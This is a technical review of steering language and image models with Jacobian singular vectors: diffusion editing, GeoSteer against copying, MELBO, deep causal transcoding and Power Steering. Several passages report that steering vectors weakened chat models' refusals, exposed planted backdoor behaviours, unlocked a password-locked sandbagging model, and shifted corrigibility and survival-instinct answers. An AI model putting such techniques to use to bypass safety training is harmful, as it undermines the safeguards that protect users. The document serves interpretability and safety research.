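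For this prompt in single precision, pushes smaller than about 10⁻¹⁰ usually have no effect, and the response to pushes between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷ is mostly rounding error. The leading singular directions become informative at push sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, depending on the noise, and remain so up to at least 0.1. Weaker directions need larger pushes to become informative.

The range is much narrower in BF16. The gaps between adjacent numbers are 65,536 times as wide as in FP32, so if the noise grew in proportion, the limit for v₁ would rise to about 0.01. Zhu and colleagues found that many operations still use FP32 internally, so the limit could be lower. In TinyLlama, Du and colleagues measured a difference of 0.92 between the final hidden states in BF16 and FP16. The same noise in Llama-3.1-8B would put the limit at about 0.0015 for v₁ and about 0.03 for v₅₀.

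## Editing and steering image generators with Jacobian directions

The experiments on classifiers, weather models and language models mostly measured how far a push moves the output. With an image generator, a person can also see what the push changed.

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. During training, developers mix each image with random noise, x = a·(image) + b·(noise) with a² + b² = 1, and teach a network to predict the noise from x. Generation starts from pure noise at time t = 1 and ends with a finished image at t = 0. At each step, the sampler uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean image as (x − b·predicted noise)/a, then moves x to a slightly less noisy mixture. The deterministic sampler DDIM can also run the steps backwards, turning a photograph into a noisy version from which the model can recover it. An editor can therefore stop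 at an intermediate step, push x in some direction, and let the model finish the picture.

Many diffusion models are U-Nets, which compress the image into a small inner layer, the bottleneck, and then expand it again. Researchers have taken the Jacobian of the map from x to the bottleneck, from the bottleneck to the predicted noise, and from x to either the predicted noise or the predicted clean image.

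The predicted noise and the predicted clean image give very different top directions. If J is the Jacobian from x to the predicted noise, the Jacobian from x to the predicted clean image is (I − bJ)/a. Suppose J is symmetric, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. A direction that J stretches by a factor of 1.2 is then scaled by 0.07 in the clean image, while one that J stretches by 0.1 is scaled by 1.53. The directions that change the predicted noise most can therefore change the clean image least. This problem does not arise for a push at the bottleneck, because x stays fixed and the two predictions change in proportion.

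### First edits and what they meant

Park, Kwon and colleagues used the Jacobian from x to the bottleneck in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), and found its leading singular vectors by power iteration. Adding a vector v directly to x sometimes produced noisy pictures, so they instead added a multiple of the change that v causes in the predicted noise. One such edit at a single step could change a subject's age, gender or species. Edits at t = 1 made coarse changes, while those at t = 0.6 changed details such as facial expression or the colour of an animal's nose.

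Someone had to look at the edited images to find out what each direction did. To avoid repeating this for every image, Park and colleagues transferred directions between images. They took the bottleneck response to direction v on the first image, projected it onto the leading response directions of the second, and converted the result back into a change to the second noisy image. Each image still requires a new singular value decomposition, but no one has to inspect the directions again.

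The transfer worked at t = 1 but worked poorly at t = 0.6. Across 15 samples, the spaces spanned by the leading bottleneck responses were most similar at t = 1 and became less similar as the noise decreased. Images therefore share directions least at the steps that allow fine edits. Their earlier paper, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), had also looked for directions that apply to all images, relying on the bottleneck space being similar everywhere.

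Some directions changed several attributes at once. One that added a beard also turned a woman into a man. Park and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data. In Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, some directions caused abrupt changes.

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, instead looked for the directions in the bottleneck that most change the predicted noise. On faces, these opened or closed the eyes and mouth or raised the eyebrows. In their examples, a direction found on one face made a similar change to others when added at the same strength. They did not measure how often this happens.

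The directions that control pose, gender and age came from a different method, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which bottleneck activations vary most across many generated images. Haas and colleagues found the principal directions harder to interpret in models trained on images of churches and bedrooms, which are less uniform than portraits.

They also built directions from labelled examples, using the same mean difference as CAA. A direction labelled for one attribute can still change others. The direction for glasses changed apparent age by 0.68 and glasses by only 0.32, as scored by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After they removed its overlap with the directions for other attributes, it changed age by 0.13 and glasses by 0.38, but its effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

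Neither group reports how many of the top directions had an effect that people could name. Park and colleagues suggest keeping about 50 directions but show edits from only the top three, so their images don't show how far down the ranking directions remain meaningful. *SCALEX* (2025), which proposes another way to explore diffusion models, argues that Jacobian methods are hard to use in large-scale analysis because they require manual inspection.

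### Edits limited to one region

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, used the Jacobian from x to the predicted clean image. Between t = 0.2 and t = 0.7, fewer than a tenth as many singular directions as there are input dimensions accounted for 98 per cent of the squared stretch. Their method, LOCO Edit, uses this to confine an edit to one part of the picture:

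1. Run DDIM backwards from the image to a time between about 0.5 and 0.7.
2. Mark a region, such as the eyes, and find the top five right singular vectors of the Jacobian from x to that region of the clean image.
3. Choose one of them, v.
4. Find the top five right singular vectors for the rest of the image and subtract v's components along them.
5. Scale the result to length 1, add a multiple of it to x, and let the model finish.

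Step 4 removes only the five strongest ways in which v could affect the surroundings, so weaker side effects can remain.

Chen and colleagues asked people to judge edits to portraits. They chose 15 directions at random for each method and applied each to three other faces with both signs, which gave 90 tests of transfer. A local edit succeeded if it changed only one feature, and a transfer succeeded if the same features changed on both faces. NoiseCLR and Asyrp, two of the methods they compared, learn directions from 100 images, while the Jacobian methods use one:

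| Method | Local edits that succeeded | Transfers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO Edit | 80% | 91% |
| Bottleneck Jacobian of Park and colleagues | 32% | 14% |
| Jacobian to the predicted noise | 37% | 24% |
| NoiseCLR | 32% | 66% |
| Asyrp | 47% | 58% |

The 80 per cent figure is the closest these papers come to a count of nameable directions. It describes directions that a mask had already aimed at one region. The test also counts a clean change of age or gender as a failure if it alters several features, which partly explains the other methods' low scores. The noise Jacobian was tested without a mask because, with the mask and step 4, its directions hardly changed the picture, as expected from the algebra above.

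The 91 per cent figure is strong evidence that directions can carry over between portraits, though this may be because portraits are so alike. The direction for the eyes is an eye-shaped pattern in the middle of the frame, where most portraits in the dataset have eyes. It still worked when the eyes differed moderately in position and shape, but did almost nothing to images without eyes.

Chen and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They assume that images lie in a few perpendicular low-dimensional spaces and prove that, as t approaches 1, the leading singular vectors span all of these spaces for every image. But their formulas also imply that the non-zero singular values become equal in this limit, which makes the choice of individual vectors within the shared space arbitrary.

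They also report that the clean-image prediction stays almost linear for pushes of length 40 at t = 0.7. However, they compared whole predicted images, which is a lenient test. If the image has length 100, and the true change and its linear approximation each have length 5 but are perpendicular, the cosine between the two resulting images is still 0.998.

Some edits are hard to find among the singular vectors. To add glasses, Chen and colleagues computed the difference d between the clean images predicted with and without the words "with glasses", and used Jᵀd as the direction. This takes one vector-Jacobian product, and the text specifies the edit.

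### The spectrum of a copied image

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce images from their training data. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* studies the Jacobian when this happens and uses its top direction to prevent the copying. The main experiments used small models trained on 4,096 greyscale portraits of 32 by 32 pixels, so the full Jacobian from x to the predicted noise is only 1,024 by 1,024. An output counted as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

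At high noise, all the singular values were nearly equal. As the noise fell, σ₁ rose well above the others, which later partly caught up. This happened in every kind of run, but in runs that ended in a copy, σ₁ rose earlier and further above the others, and they then caught up more fully.

In the second phase, only one training image c is compatible with x, so the noise must be (x − a·c)/b. The Jacobian of this expression is the identity matrix divided by b, so all its singular values are equal.

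Runs became hard to divert as σ₁ rose. For 5,000 runs that ended in copies, the paper searched for small changes to the remaining steps that would produce a different image. When the search began ten steps before the sharpest rise in the gap between σ₁ and σ₂, changes averaging 0.003 per pixel at each step diverted 96 per cent of runs. This fell to 54 per cent when the search began at the sharpest rise and 7 per cent when it began ten steps after. Random changes of the same size almost never worked.

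### Steering away from copies

GeoSteer, the paper's steering method, reverses the part of each step that lies along v₁. If δ is the movement of x that the predicted noise causes, GeoSteer replaces it with

δ′ = δ − 2(v₁·δ)v₁.

This leaves the length of δ unchanged, and the result does not depend on the arbitrary sign of v₁. After each altered step, GeoSteer recomputes v₁ at the new x.

In the most heavily trained DDIM model, copying fell from 51.6 to 7.6 per cent. In a model using rectified flow, a related method that predicts the direction from noise to image, copying fell from 60.2 to 8.0 per cent. The direction of δ changed by a median of only about 4 degrees, so v₁ accounted for about 3.5 per cent of δ's length. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions would typically account for about 3 per cent.

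A control experiment turned δ by the same angle towards a random direction. Copying stayed at 50.8 and 58.6 per cent, so the effect depended on the choice of direction. This comparison did not include v₂ or v₁₀, so it does not show that v₁ is better than either.

A direction can therefore be useful even if it is valid for only one image at one step. People editing images want to reuse directions because someone has to find out what each one does. GeoSteer is always used to steer generation off the path towards a copy, so nobody needs to interpret v₁ or reuse it on another image. Recomputing it takes time, as it does in weather forecasting, but no human judgement.

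Steering made the images worse as measured by FID, which rose from 47.2 to 61.3 with DDIM and from 33.5 to 42.5 with rectified flow. FID measures how much the features of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. According to the paper, copies of real photographs lower FID artificially. In a related experiment, discarding the copies from an ordinary model's output raised FID from 54.9 to 59.6. Having fewer copies cannot fully explain the increase under steering, because steering also raised FID from 64.9 to 74.0 early in training, when only 1.4 per cent of DDIM's outputs were copies.

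A related experiment penalised σ₁² during training, much as Roth and colleagues did with classifiers. Copying fell from 8.8 to 1.6 per cent, and FID rose to 59.8, about the same as the ordinary model's FID when its copies are excluded. Each training update took almost four times as long.

### Stable Diffusion

At each step, Stable Diffusion v1.4 predicts the noise with and without the text prompt, and the sampler multiplies the difference g by 7.5 to make the image follow the prompt. GeoSteer uses the Jacobian of g with respect to x. The full Jacobian is too large to compute, so GeoSteer estimates v₁ by power iteration in single precision, starting each search after the first from the direction found by the previous one. For the first 18 of 50 steps, it reverses the part of g along v₁ and shrinks the result to 70 per cent of its length. This adds 39 rounds of power iteration. Each round evaluates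 g at two nearby points and then runs a backward pass, so the search takes more computation than generating the image.

The test used 500 prompts known to produce copies, with four images for each. The paper also tried the Jacobian from x to an inner layer of the network, keeping the rest of the method the same. An image counted as a near-copy if its similarity to a known training image was at least 0.5 on a scale where identical images score 1:

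| Steering | Near-copies | Match with prompt (CLIP) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 0.279 | 119.4 |
| Inner-layer Jacobian | 14.2% | 0.270 | 109.2 |
| Jacobian of g | 9.6% | 0.262 | 102.7 |

Here FID improved, probably because the unsteered set contained many near-identical pictures. The top directions of the two Jacobians overlapped only partly, with a squared cosine of about 0.29 in a pilot test, but using either one reduced copying. Both versions also shrink g, so some of the fall from 30.3 per cent may come from weaker guidance by the prompt. GeoSteer also worked alongside other methods. For example, adding it to one that adjusts the starting noise cut near-copies from 19.1 to 2.5 per cent.

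On 100 prompts that did not produce copies, steering lowered the match with the prompt from 0.268 to 0.251, the same 0.017 drop as on prompts that did, so it would be better to steer only when a copy is likely. The paper's detector estimates how evenly the Jacobian's stretch is spread. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.956 on the DDIM portraits and 0.974 on Stable Diffusion prompts, but the Stable Diffusion score was only 0.712 when the text encoder ignored the padding after each prompt.

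## Learning vectors that change a later layer most

The image-editing methods computed singular vectors first and chose the size of the push afterwards. Another approach is to fix the size first and search for the direction with the largest effect at that size. Mack and Turner (2024) did this with language models in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, hoping to bring out behaviours that nobody had thought to look for. Their method is known as MELBO.

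### The objective and its small-push limit

MELBO adds one vector θ to the residual stream at a source layer, at every token, and adjusts it by gradient ascent until it changes the activations at a target layer as much as possible. The length of θ stays fixed at R. If Zᵢₜ(θ) is the target-layer activation at token t of prompt i, the objective is

maximise Σᵢ (Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖^p)^(1/q) subject to ‖θ‖ = R.

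Mack and Turner set p to 2 or 4, which concentrates the change on a few tokens. They suggest layer 8 as the source and a target eight layers before the end. The search needs no examples of a wanted behaviour, and they often run it on a single prompt. To get many vectors, they train one at a time and require each to be perpendicular to all earlier ones.

With one prompt and p = 2, this is the problem that defines a conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation in weather forecasting. A Taylor expansion shows how its solution relates to the singular vectors. Write θ = Rv, where v has length 1, and let D(θ) stack the changes at all tokens into one long vector. Then

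D(Rv) = R Jv + (R²/2) B(v, v) + …,

where J is the Jacobian from θ to the stacked activations and B(v, v) is their second derivative along v. Dividing the squared length by R² does not affect which v is best, and gives

‖D(Rv)‖² / R² = ‖Jv‖² + R (Jv)·B(v, v) + …

As R goes to zero, only ‖Jv‖² remains, and the top singular direction v₁ maximises it. Requiring each later vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones then yields v₂, v₃ and so on, provided that each search finds the true maximum. At larger R the second term shifts the solution, and the shift is greater when σ₁ and σ₂ are close, because a small correction can then outweigh the difference between them. The second term also changes sign when v does, so at finite R the objective is usually larger for one sign of v₁ than for the other.

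The vectors Mack and Turner used were well outside this limit. J maps its singular directions to perpendicular responses. Mack compared the responses to 32 perpendicular vectors in Qwen-14B-Chat and found an average cosine of 0.25 between pairs. The cosine was 0.52 for two vectors that affected the model's behaviour in similar ways. These vectors therefore cannot be singular directions acting within the linear range.

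### What the vectors did

The clearest result is in arithmetic. Qwen-1.8B-Base, a small model without chat training, was asked to multiply two sums after seeing an example that gave only the final answer. It got 11 per cent of such problems right. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on one of these prompts, and seven of them made the model write out its working. One of the seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63 per cent.

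A vector trained on one prompt can therefore work on similar prompts. However, the original prompt had lowered accuracy by encouraging the model to answer immediately, and Mack and Turner did not compare the vector with an instruction to show its working. The 63 per cent figure also comes from just one of 32 vectors.

Some vectors affected a much wider range of prompts. One made Qwen-14B-Chat answer questions about taming cats or mining diamonds as if they were about the video game Minecraft. It also introduced mistakes. The steered model recommended taming a wolf with fish, which does not work in the game, although the unsteered model answered correctly when asked about Minecraft. Mack and Turner also report that some vectors weakened a chat model's refusals or exposed behaviours planted during fine-tuning, but the method missed a subtler planted behaviour.

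Random vectors of the same length usually reworded the model's ordinary answer or changed nothing. Mack's impression was that random vectors of any length failed to produce text that was both fluent and meaningfully different. He published the random outputs but did not score them, so the contrast with trained vectors is based on reading examples. Many of the trained vectors also did little. On the prompt that produced the Minecraft vector, most of the 32 trained vectors only reworded the usual answer.

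If R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner tuned R by hand and found a useful value in between for most of their examples.

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* (2024), a four-day student replication, measured this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 128 vectors. Another language model judged whether each answer was comprehensible. Coherence began to fall when R passed 0.55, and beyond about 0.9 the answers were mostly nonsense. The most interesting behaviours appeared around 0.7 to 0.75. The students did not find a Minecraft vector, but some vectors switched the language to German, Vietnamese or Chinese, and two made the model respond like a crisis helpline even when the user asked for a joke.

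*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that such a search can find behaviours nobody expected. Its main drawback, according to the paper, is that it does not guarantee that any of the trained vectors will produce a given behaviour.

Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular does not guarantee different behaviours either. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024) describes more than 800 perpendicular vectors that all made a small Qwen chat model write computer code. One commenter suggested that there may be only a few true directions, and that each vector works because it has a component along one of them. But the squared cosines between one direction and 800 perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so a single shared direction can typically account for only about 3.5 per cent of each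 vector's length, and five shared directions for about 8 per cent. The explanation therefore works only if a very small push along a true direction is enough to make the model write code.

### Deep causal transcoding

MELBO measures only how far the target layer moves. In a second post, *Deep causal transcoding* (2024), Mack also modelled where it moves. Let Δ(θ) be the change at the target layer, averaged over tokens and prompts, when θ is added at the source layer. He approximates this function, which passes through about ten layers of the transformer, by a network with one hidden layer:

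Δ(θ) ≈ Σₗ αₗ σ(vₗ·θ) uₗ.

Each hidden unit has an input direction vₗ, an output direction uₗ and a strength αₗ. The input direction serves as a steering vector. The function σ(x) is x, x² or exp(x) − 1. The fit is meant to match the derivatives of Δ at zero, so the choice of σ determines which derivatives matter.

When σ(x) = x, only the first derivative matters, and the task is to write the Jacobian as a sum of terms αₗuₗvₗᵀ. Many such sums give the same matrix. If the input directions vₗ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions uₗ, the sum is the singular value decomposition, which is unique up to sign when the singular values differ.

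But the directions a model uses may not be perpendicular. For example, suppose it reads the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with equal strength and writes each to a separate output. The Jacobian then has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and its right singular vectors are about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first lies halfway between the model's two directions and the second is proportional to their difference, so neither singular vector matches a direction the model uses.

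With σ(x) = x², the fit uses the second derivatives, which form a three-way table. Decomposing this table can recover directions that are not perpendicular, as long as they do not overlap too much, but it takes more computation.

The exponential version uses derivatives of every order, yet it needs less computation than the quadratic one. When all the terms of the Taylor series are added up, they give u·Δ(Rv), the part of the actual change along u for a push of length R. One run of the model at that length therefore replaces all the derivatives, provided that R is small enough for the series to converge. If there is only one hidden unit, choosing the best u turns this into the length of Δ(Rv), which is essentially MELBO's objective. The algorithm works as follows:

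1. Start from approximate singular vectors of the Jacobian.
2. Make the input directions vₗ perpendicular to one another.
3. Replace each uₗ with Δ(Rvₗ), and each vₗ with J(Rvₗ)ᵀuₗ, where J(Rvₗ) is the Jacobian at the pushed activation.
4. Scale all the vectors to length 1 and repeat steps 2 to 4.

When R is very small, Δ(Rv) is close to RJv and the Jacobian hardly changes, so the procedure becomes power iteration on a block of vectors. At the values of R used in practice, the procedure uses the Jacobian away from the starting point. Because step 3 follows step 2, the final directions need not be perpendicular.

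Mack chooses R by comparing the model's response to random pushes with the linear prediction, and increasing R until the discrepancy reaches a fixed level. He does this deliberately to search where the linear approximation has begun to fail. The same level worked for several models of about 7 billion parameters, but on one specially trained version of Mistral-7B the resulting push was too small to be useful, and he had to quadruple it.

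The procedure usually converges in about ten rounds, whereas the original method took 100 to 1,000 steps. For one prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model, it finds 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one graphics card. This takes 5,120 backward passes, compared with 4,096 for computing the full Jacobian.

### How the linear version compared

Mack compared the versions on Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat. He shuffled a set of prompts and trained each version on the first 2 to 16 of them. He then used the first 32, which included the training prompts, to choose the best vector, and tested it on the last 100. The score measured how strongly the start of the model's reply leaned towards complying with a request rather than declining it.

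The exponential version scored highest, at about 8, and the quadratic version scored nearly as high. The full singular value decomposition scored about −6, even though Mack tried both signs of 256 singular directions. More training prompts made little difference to any version.

However, a rougher linear version also scored about 8. It multiplies the Jacobian by a random matrix that reduces the output to 32 numbers, then takes the singular vectors of the product. Each row of the product is a random mixture of the Jacobian's right singular vectors, weighted by their singular values.

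Mack concludes that strict perpendicularity harms the full decomposition. But the input directions of the rougher version are perpendicular too, so this cannot be the whole explanation. He also tested every version at the same R, which may have been too large for pushes along the leading singular directions. The score did not measure fluency, and Mack did not compare the vectors with CAA.

*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses deep causal transcoding as a baseline alongside CAA, also ranks the exponential version above the other two. Mack tested this version on mathematics as well, using a model that other researchers had trained to give weak answers unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 3 per cent of the problems without the password and 65 per cent with it. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight questions and chose the best one using 32 others. That vector raised accuracy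 without the password to 23 per cent.

### Whether derivatives at zero are enough

Readers of both posts asked whether the search at finite R is necessary. A commenter on the first post asked whether the top singular vector of the Jacobian would work as well. Mack had not tried exactly that, but he had computed the first few eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of MELBO's objective at θ = 0. On one prompt with Qwen-1.8B, none of these vectors had an interesting effect, whatever length he scaled them to, so he thought the full search was needed.

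The reader replied that the Hessian would miss directions that have no effect yet but would have one after a larger push. This reader had assumed that the objective involved the final probabilities. After Mack explained that it measured the change at a later layer, the reader agreed that the Hessian's eigenvectors should be the same as the singular vectors. This follows from the expansion above with p = 2 and q = 1, where the Hessian is 2JᵀJ. However, the singular vectors would also miss directions that have an effect only after a larger push.

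For example, suppose that pushes a and b produce the outputs 0.5a and 10·max(0, b − 1). At zero, every derivative with respect to b is zero, including the higher ones, so the top singular direction is a. But a push of length 2 moves the output by 1 along a and by 10 along b. A search at length 2 can find b if it starts with b slightly above 1.

In the comments on the second post, another reader suspected that derivatives describe only local behaviour. This objection is fair for the linear and quadratic versions, but it applies less to the exponential version, which runs the model with a vector of length R. A researcher from an earlier project added a related result. That project had found Jacobians of limited use for identifying features in language models, and using Jacobians to the final layer instead of between adjacent layers had changed little.

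However, the rougher linear version uses only first derivatives at zero, and its best vector scored about as well as the exponential version's. At least for that behaviour, the Jacobian contained a useful direction that its leading singular vectors did not isolate.

### Flat plateaus around activations

If networks behave like the example with a and b, their output should stay almost constant for small pushes and then change quickly. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel looked for this in GPT-2 Small. They rotated the last token's activation in random directions at an early layer, keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by about two thirds of its length. When they started from an artificial activation drawn at random, the predictions changed immediately.

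They also found that the plateau was shorter in the direction of another real activation than in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because better random baselines seemed to explain much of the difference.

*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) found plateaus much larger than the polytopes of earlier work, which are regions where a network of on-off units is exactly linear. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the edges of these plateaus sharpen with more training compute, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Activation plateaus* (2025) describes the same pattern between two real inputs, with little change for most of the way and a sudden jump somewhere in the middle. When the edge is sharper, a derivative at the centre of the plateau can reveal less about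 the other side.

Plateaus are wider in some directions than in others. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) tested contrastive directions, built like CAA vectors, in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Rotations towards Mandarin text, for instance, left the plateau at much smaller angles than rotations in random directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of Mandarin in the output peaked at about 80 per cent after a rotation of roughly 20 degrees. The text began to change at about the angle where the later layers began to respond, so steering along this direction worked only beyond the plateau.

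*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measured the shape of the plateau's edge, including along MELBO directions. If the response depended on a sensitivity matrix such as JᵀJ, the pushes that just reach the edge in the plane of two directions would form an ellipse. The test fits the curve

|a/a₀|^s + |b/b₀|^s = 1,

where a and b are the push's components along the two directions and a₀ and b₀ are the distances to the edge along each one alone. An ellipse has s = 2. A larger s means that a mixture needs a longer push than a sensitivity matrix would predict. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, where a sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split activations into many rarely active components:

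| Directions | Mean s | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences between activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The departure from an ellipse is small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture needs a push about 6 per cent longer than either one alone at s = 2.42, and about 3 per cent longer at s = 2.21. The departure is real for contrastive directions, which gave similar results in five other models. The MELBO result is weaker evidence, because its interval almost reaches 2 and MELBO selects directions that have a larger effect than their neighbours.

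Even if the edge is nearly elliptical, the Jacobian at the centre may not predict it, because the best-fitting ellipse may differ from the one JᵀJ gives. Neither of the 2026 studies pushed along the Jacobian's singular directions.

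## Power Steering: singular vectors between two layers as steering vectors

Mack thought MELBO had to search at a finite push size, because the few second-derivative directions he had tried on one prompt had no interesting effect. In March 2026, Omar Ayyub tested singular directions on many more layers and prompts. His post, *Power Steering*, reports that they steer about as well as MELBO's vectors and take much less computation to find. An ICML 2026 paper by Ayyub and Strand extends the comparison to seven sets of questions. The method is named after power iteration.

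### Finding and scaling the vectors

Power Steering adds the same vector at every token of a prompt at a source layer, and treats the activations at a later target layer as a function of that vector. Ayyub uses block power iteration to compute the 12 leading right singular vectors of this function's Jacobian J. To first order, these are the vectors that MELBO would find if its steering vectors had a very small norm.

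Ayyub uses backpropagation to compute both Jᵀw and Jv. To get Jv, the program computes Jᵀu for a placeholder vector u, then backpropagates through that calculation to find the gradient of v·(Jᵀu) with respect to u. This gradient is Jv because v·(Jᵀu) equals u·(Jv).

Ayyub estimates about 15 forward passes per pair of layers by counting three passes in each of five rounds. But in his simplified code, each round takes one forward pass and three backward passes for a single vector, so 12 vectors would need about 180 backward passes. This is still far fewer than MELBO needs. Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, takes even fewer backward passes per vector, but Ayyub did not include it in his comparison.

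The method was fast enough that Ayyub could examine every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Doing this for one prompt took about 30 minutes on eight A100 graphics cards. For each vector, he measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering, and he generated text for layer pairs where a vector's divergence exceeded 0.5.

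Some lower-ranked vectors changed the predictions more than the leading ones, which can happen when the ranking uses Euclidean length at the target layer. A high divergence didn't always mean a change in behaviour. Sometimes the model only changed its formatting, or wrote one odd token and then continued almost as before.

Ayyub first scaled every steering vector to a length of 10. The residual-stream activations had lengths of 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones, so the vector could be twice as long as the activation or less than 2 per cent of its length. Steering in early layers produced gibberish, and steering in late layers did little. Setting the vector's length to 0.35 times that of the activation gave more consistent results. Adding a vector of that size at right angles to the activation rotates it by about 19 degrees. This is close to the rotation at which Qwen3-1.7B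 wrote the most Mandarin in the plateau experiments, and far too large to assume that the linear approximation holds.

Even a relative scale will not suit every vector. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million outputs from three small models, steered with mean-difference vectors like those of CAA and with directions from trained classifiers. As the push size grew, the success rate rose and then fell. For some concepts, the vector went from having no effect to making the output incoherent within a narrow range of push sizes. A map made at one push size will therefore miss some directions that would work at another.

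### Comparisons with MELBO and CAA

The comparisons use multiple-choice questions that Anthropic published to study risks from advanced AI, for example whether a model would consent to being replaced by a new version. In each question, one answer matches the tendency under study and another opposes it. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of these answers at the first token of the reply, the logit difference is

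m = z⁺ − z⁻.

A steering vector's effect is the amount by which it changes m. The ICML paper also uses another language model to judge the model's written replies. The two metrics can give different results because m can rise even as the model becomes less likely to give either answer.

Ayyub and Strand tested Qwen3-14B on seven of these evaluations. Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering closely matched MELBO when measured by logit difference, but MELBO had a modest advantage in written replies.

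The March post describes an earlier test on the same model. One of its two datasets concerned corrigibility, meaning acceptance of human correction or shutdown, and the other concerned survival instinct. Ayyub built the vectors as follows:

| Method | Prompts used | Source layer | Candidate vectors | Vector chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 150 | 22 | 1 | The only one |
| MELBO | 1 | 7 | 12 | Number 5 |
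| Power Steering | 1 | 7 | 12 | Number 9 |
| Power Steering with summed Jacobians | 32 | 7 | 12 | Number 3 |

He tested them on 60 prompts from each dataset, chosen so that neither letter was usually the corrigible answer. Otherwise, a vector that only made the model answer A more often could appear to change how corrigible it was.

MELBO and Power Steering had similar effects, and both changed the answers more than CAA did. Every method worked better on the corrigibility questions than on the survival questions. All of them moved the median of m, but on many prompts m stayed on the wrong side of zero. CAA's one clear advantage was that the model always chose an answer at every strength tested. With the other methods, strong steering produced more replies that chose neither A nor B, usually more in one direction than in the other.

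CAA uses labelled answers to compute its vector. As Braun describes, each CAA pair consists of the same prompt followed by either the matching or the opposing answer. Power Steering and MELBO compute their vectors without the answers, but Ayyub used the answers afterwards to choose the best of 12 vectors. He looked for a large change in m that grew steadily with the push, apparently on the same prompts he then used for the comparison.

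Choosing settings this way probably did not create the effects. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, selected layers and strengths for CAA on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on another. Over 109 such settings, the probability of the desired answer rose by a mean of 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. But Ayyub's comparison gave CAA one candidate and the other methods 12, and it had no random baseline. In Raj's tests, random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on average, but the fair control for Ayyub's comparison would be the best of 12 random vectors, each tried with both signs.

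The source layers also complicate the comparison. Ayyub used strengths from −25 to 25 for every method, but activations tend to be longer in later layers. If strength measures the length of the added vector for every method, a strength of 25 disturbed the activations proportionally more at layer 7 than at layer 22. This could explain some of the stronger steering by MELBO and Power Steering, as well as the unclear answers they produced. Ayyub also reports that the model's choices changed roughly in proportion to the strength, but he had favoured vectors with that property.

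These problems affect the similarity between MELBO and Power Steering less, because both used the same layers and number of candidates. Their vectors also had much higher cosines with each other than random vectors in 5,120 dimensions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Ayyub thinks Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family, was very likely trained on these datasets, so the results may partly reflect earlier training on the questions.

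### Arithmetic in a small base model

The largest effect in the post comes from a case modelled on Mack's arithmetic experiment. Ayyub gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has no chat training, examples that stated only final answers. He then gave it problems such as finding a*b when a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. The model usually copied the pattern and guessed, and was right about 6 per cent of the time.

He computed singular vectors for all 378 pairs of layers and generated answers for each pair. The best vector, computed between layers 7 and 25, raised accuracy to 90 per cent by making the model write out its working. Ayyub then tested this vector and another successful one, computed between layers 9 and 18, on further problems:

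| Task | Unsteered | Vector from layers 7 and 25 | Vector from layers 9 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original problem | 7.5% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Adding numbers of two digits | 0.0% | 71.2% | 68.8% |
| Problems with a third variable | 6.2% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Several operations in a row | 11.2% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| Simpler word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Harder word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% | 54.0% |

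The best vector's accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the search to 80 per cent on similar problems. A drop is expected after choosing the best of many candidates, but 10 points is small compared with the gain of more than 70, so selection cannot explain the result. The vectors also worked on tasks with different operations and numbers of variables.

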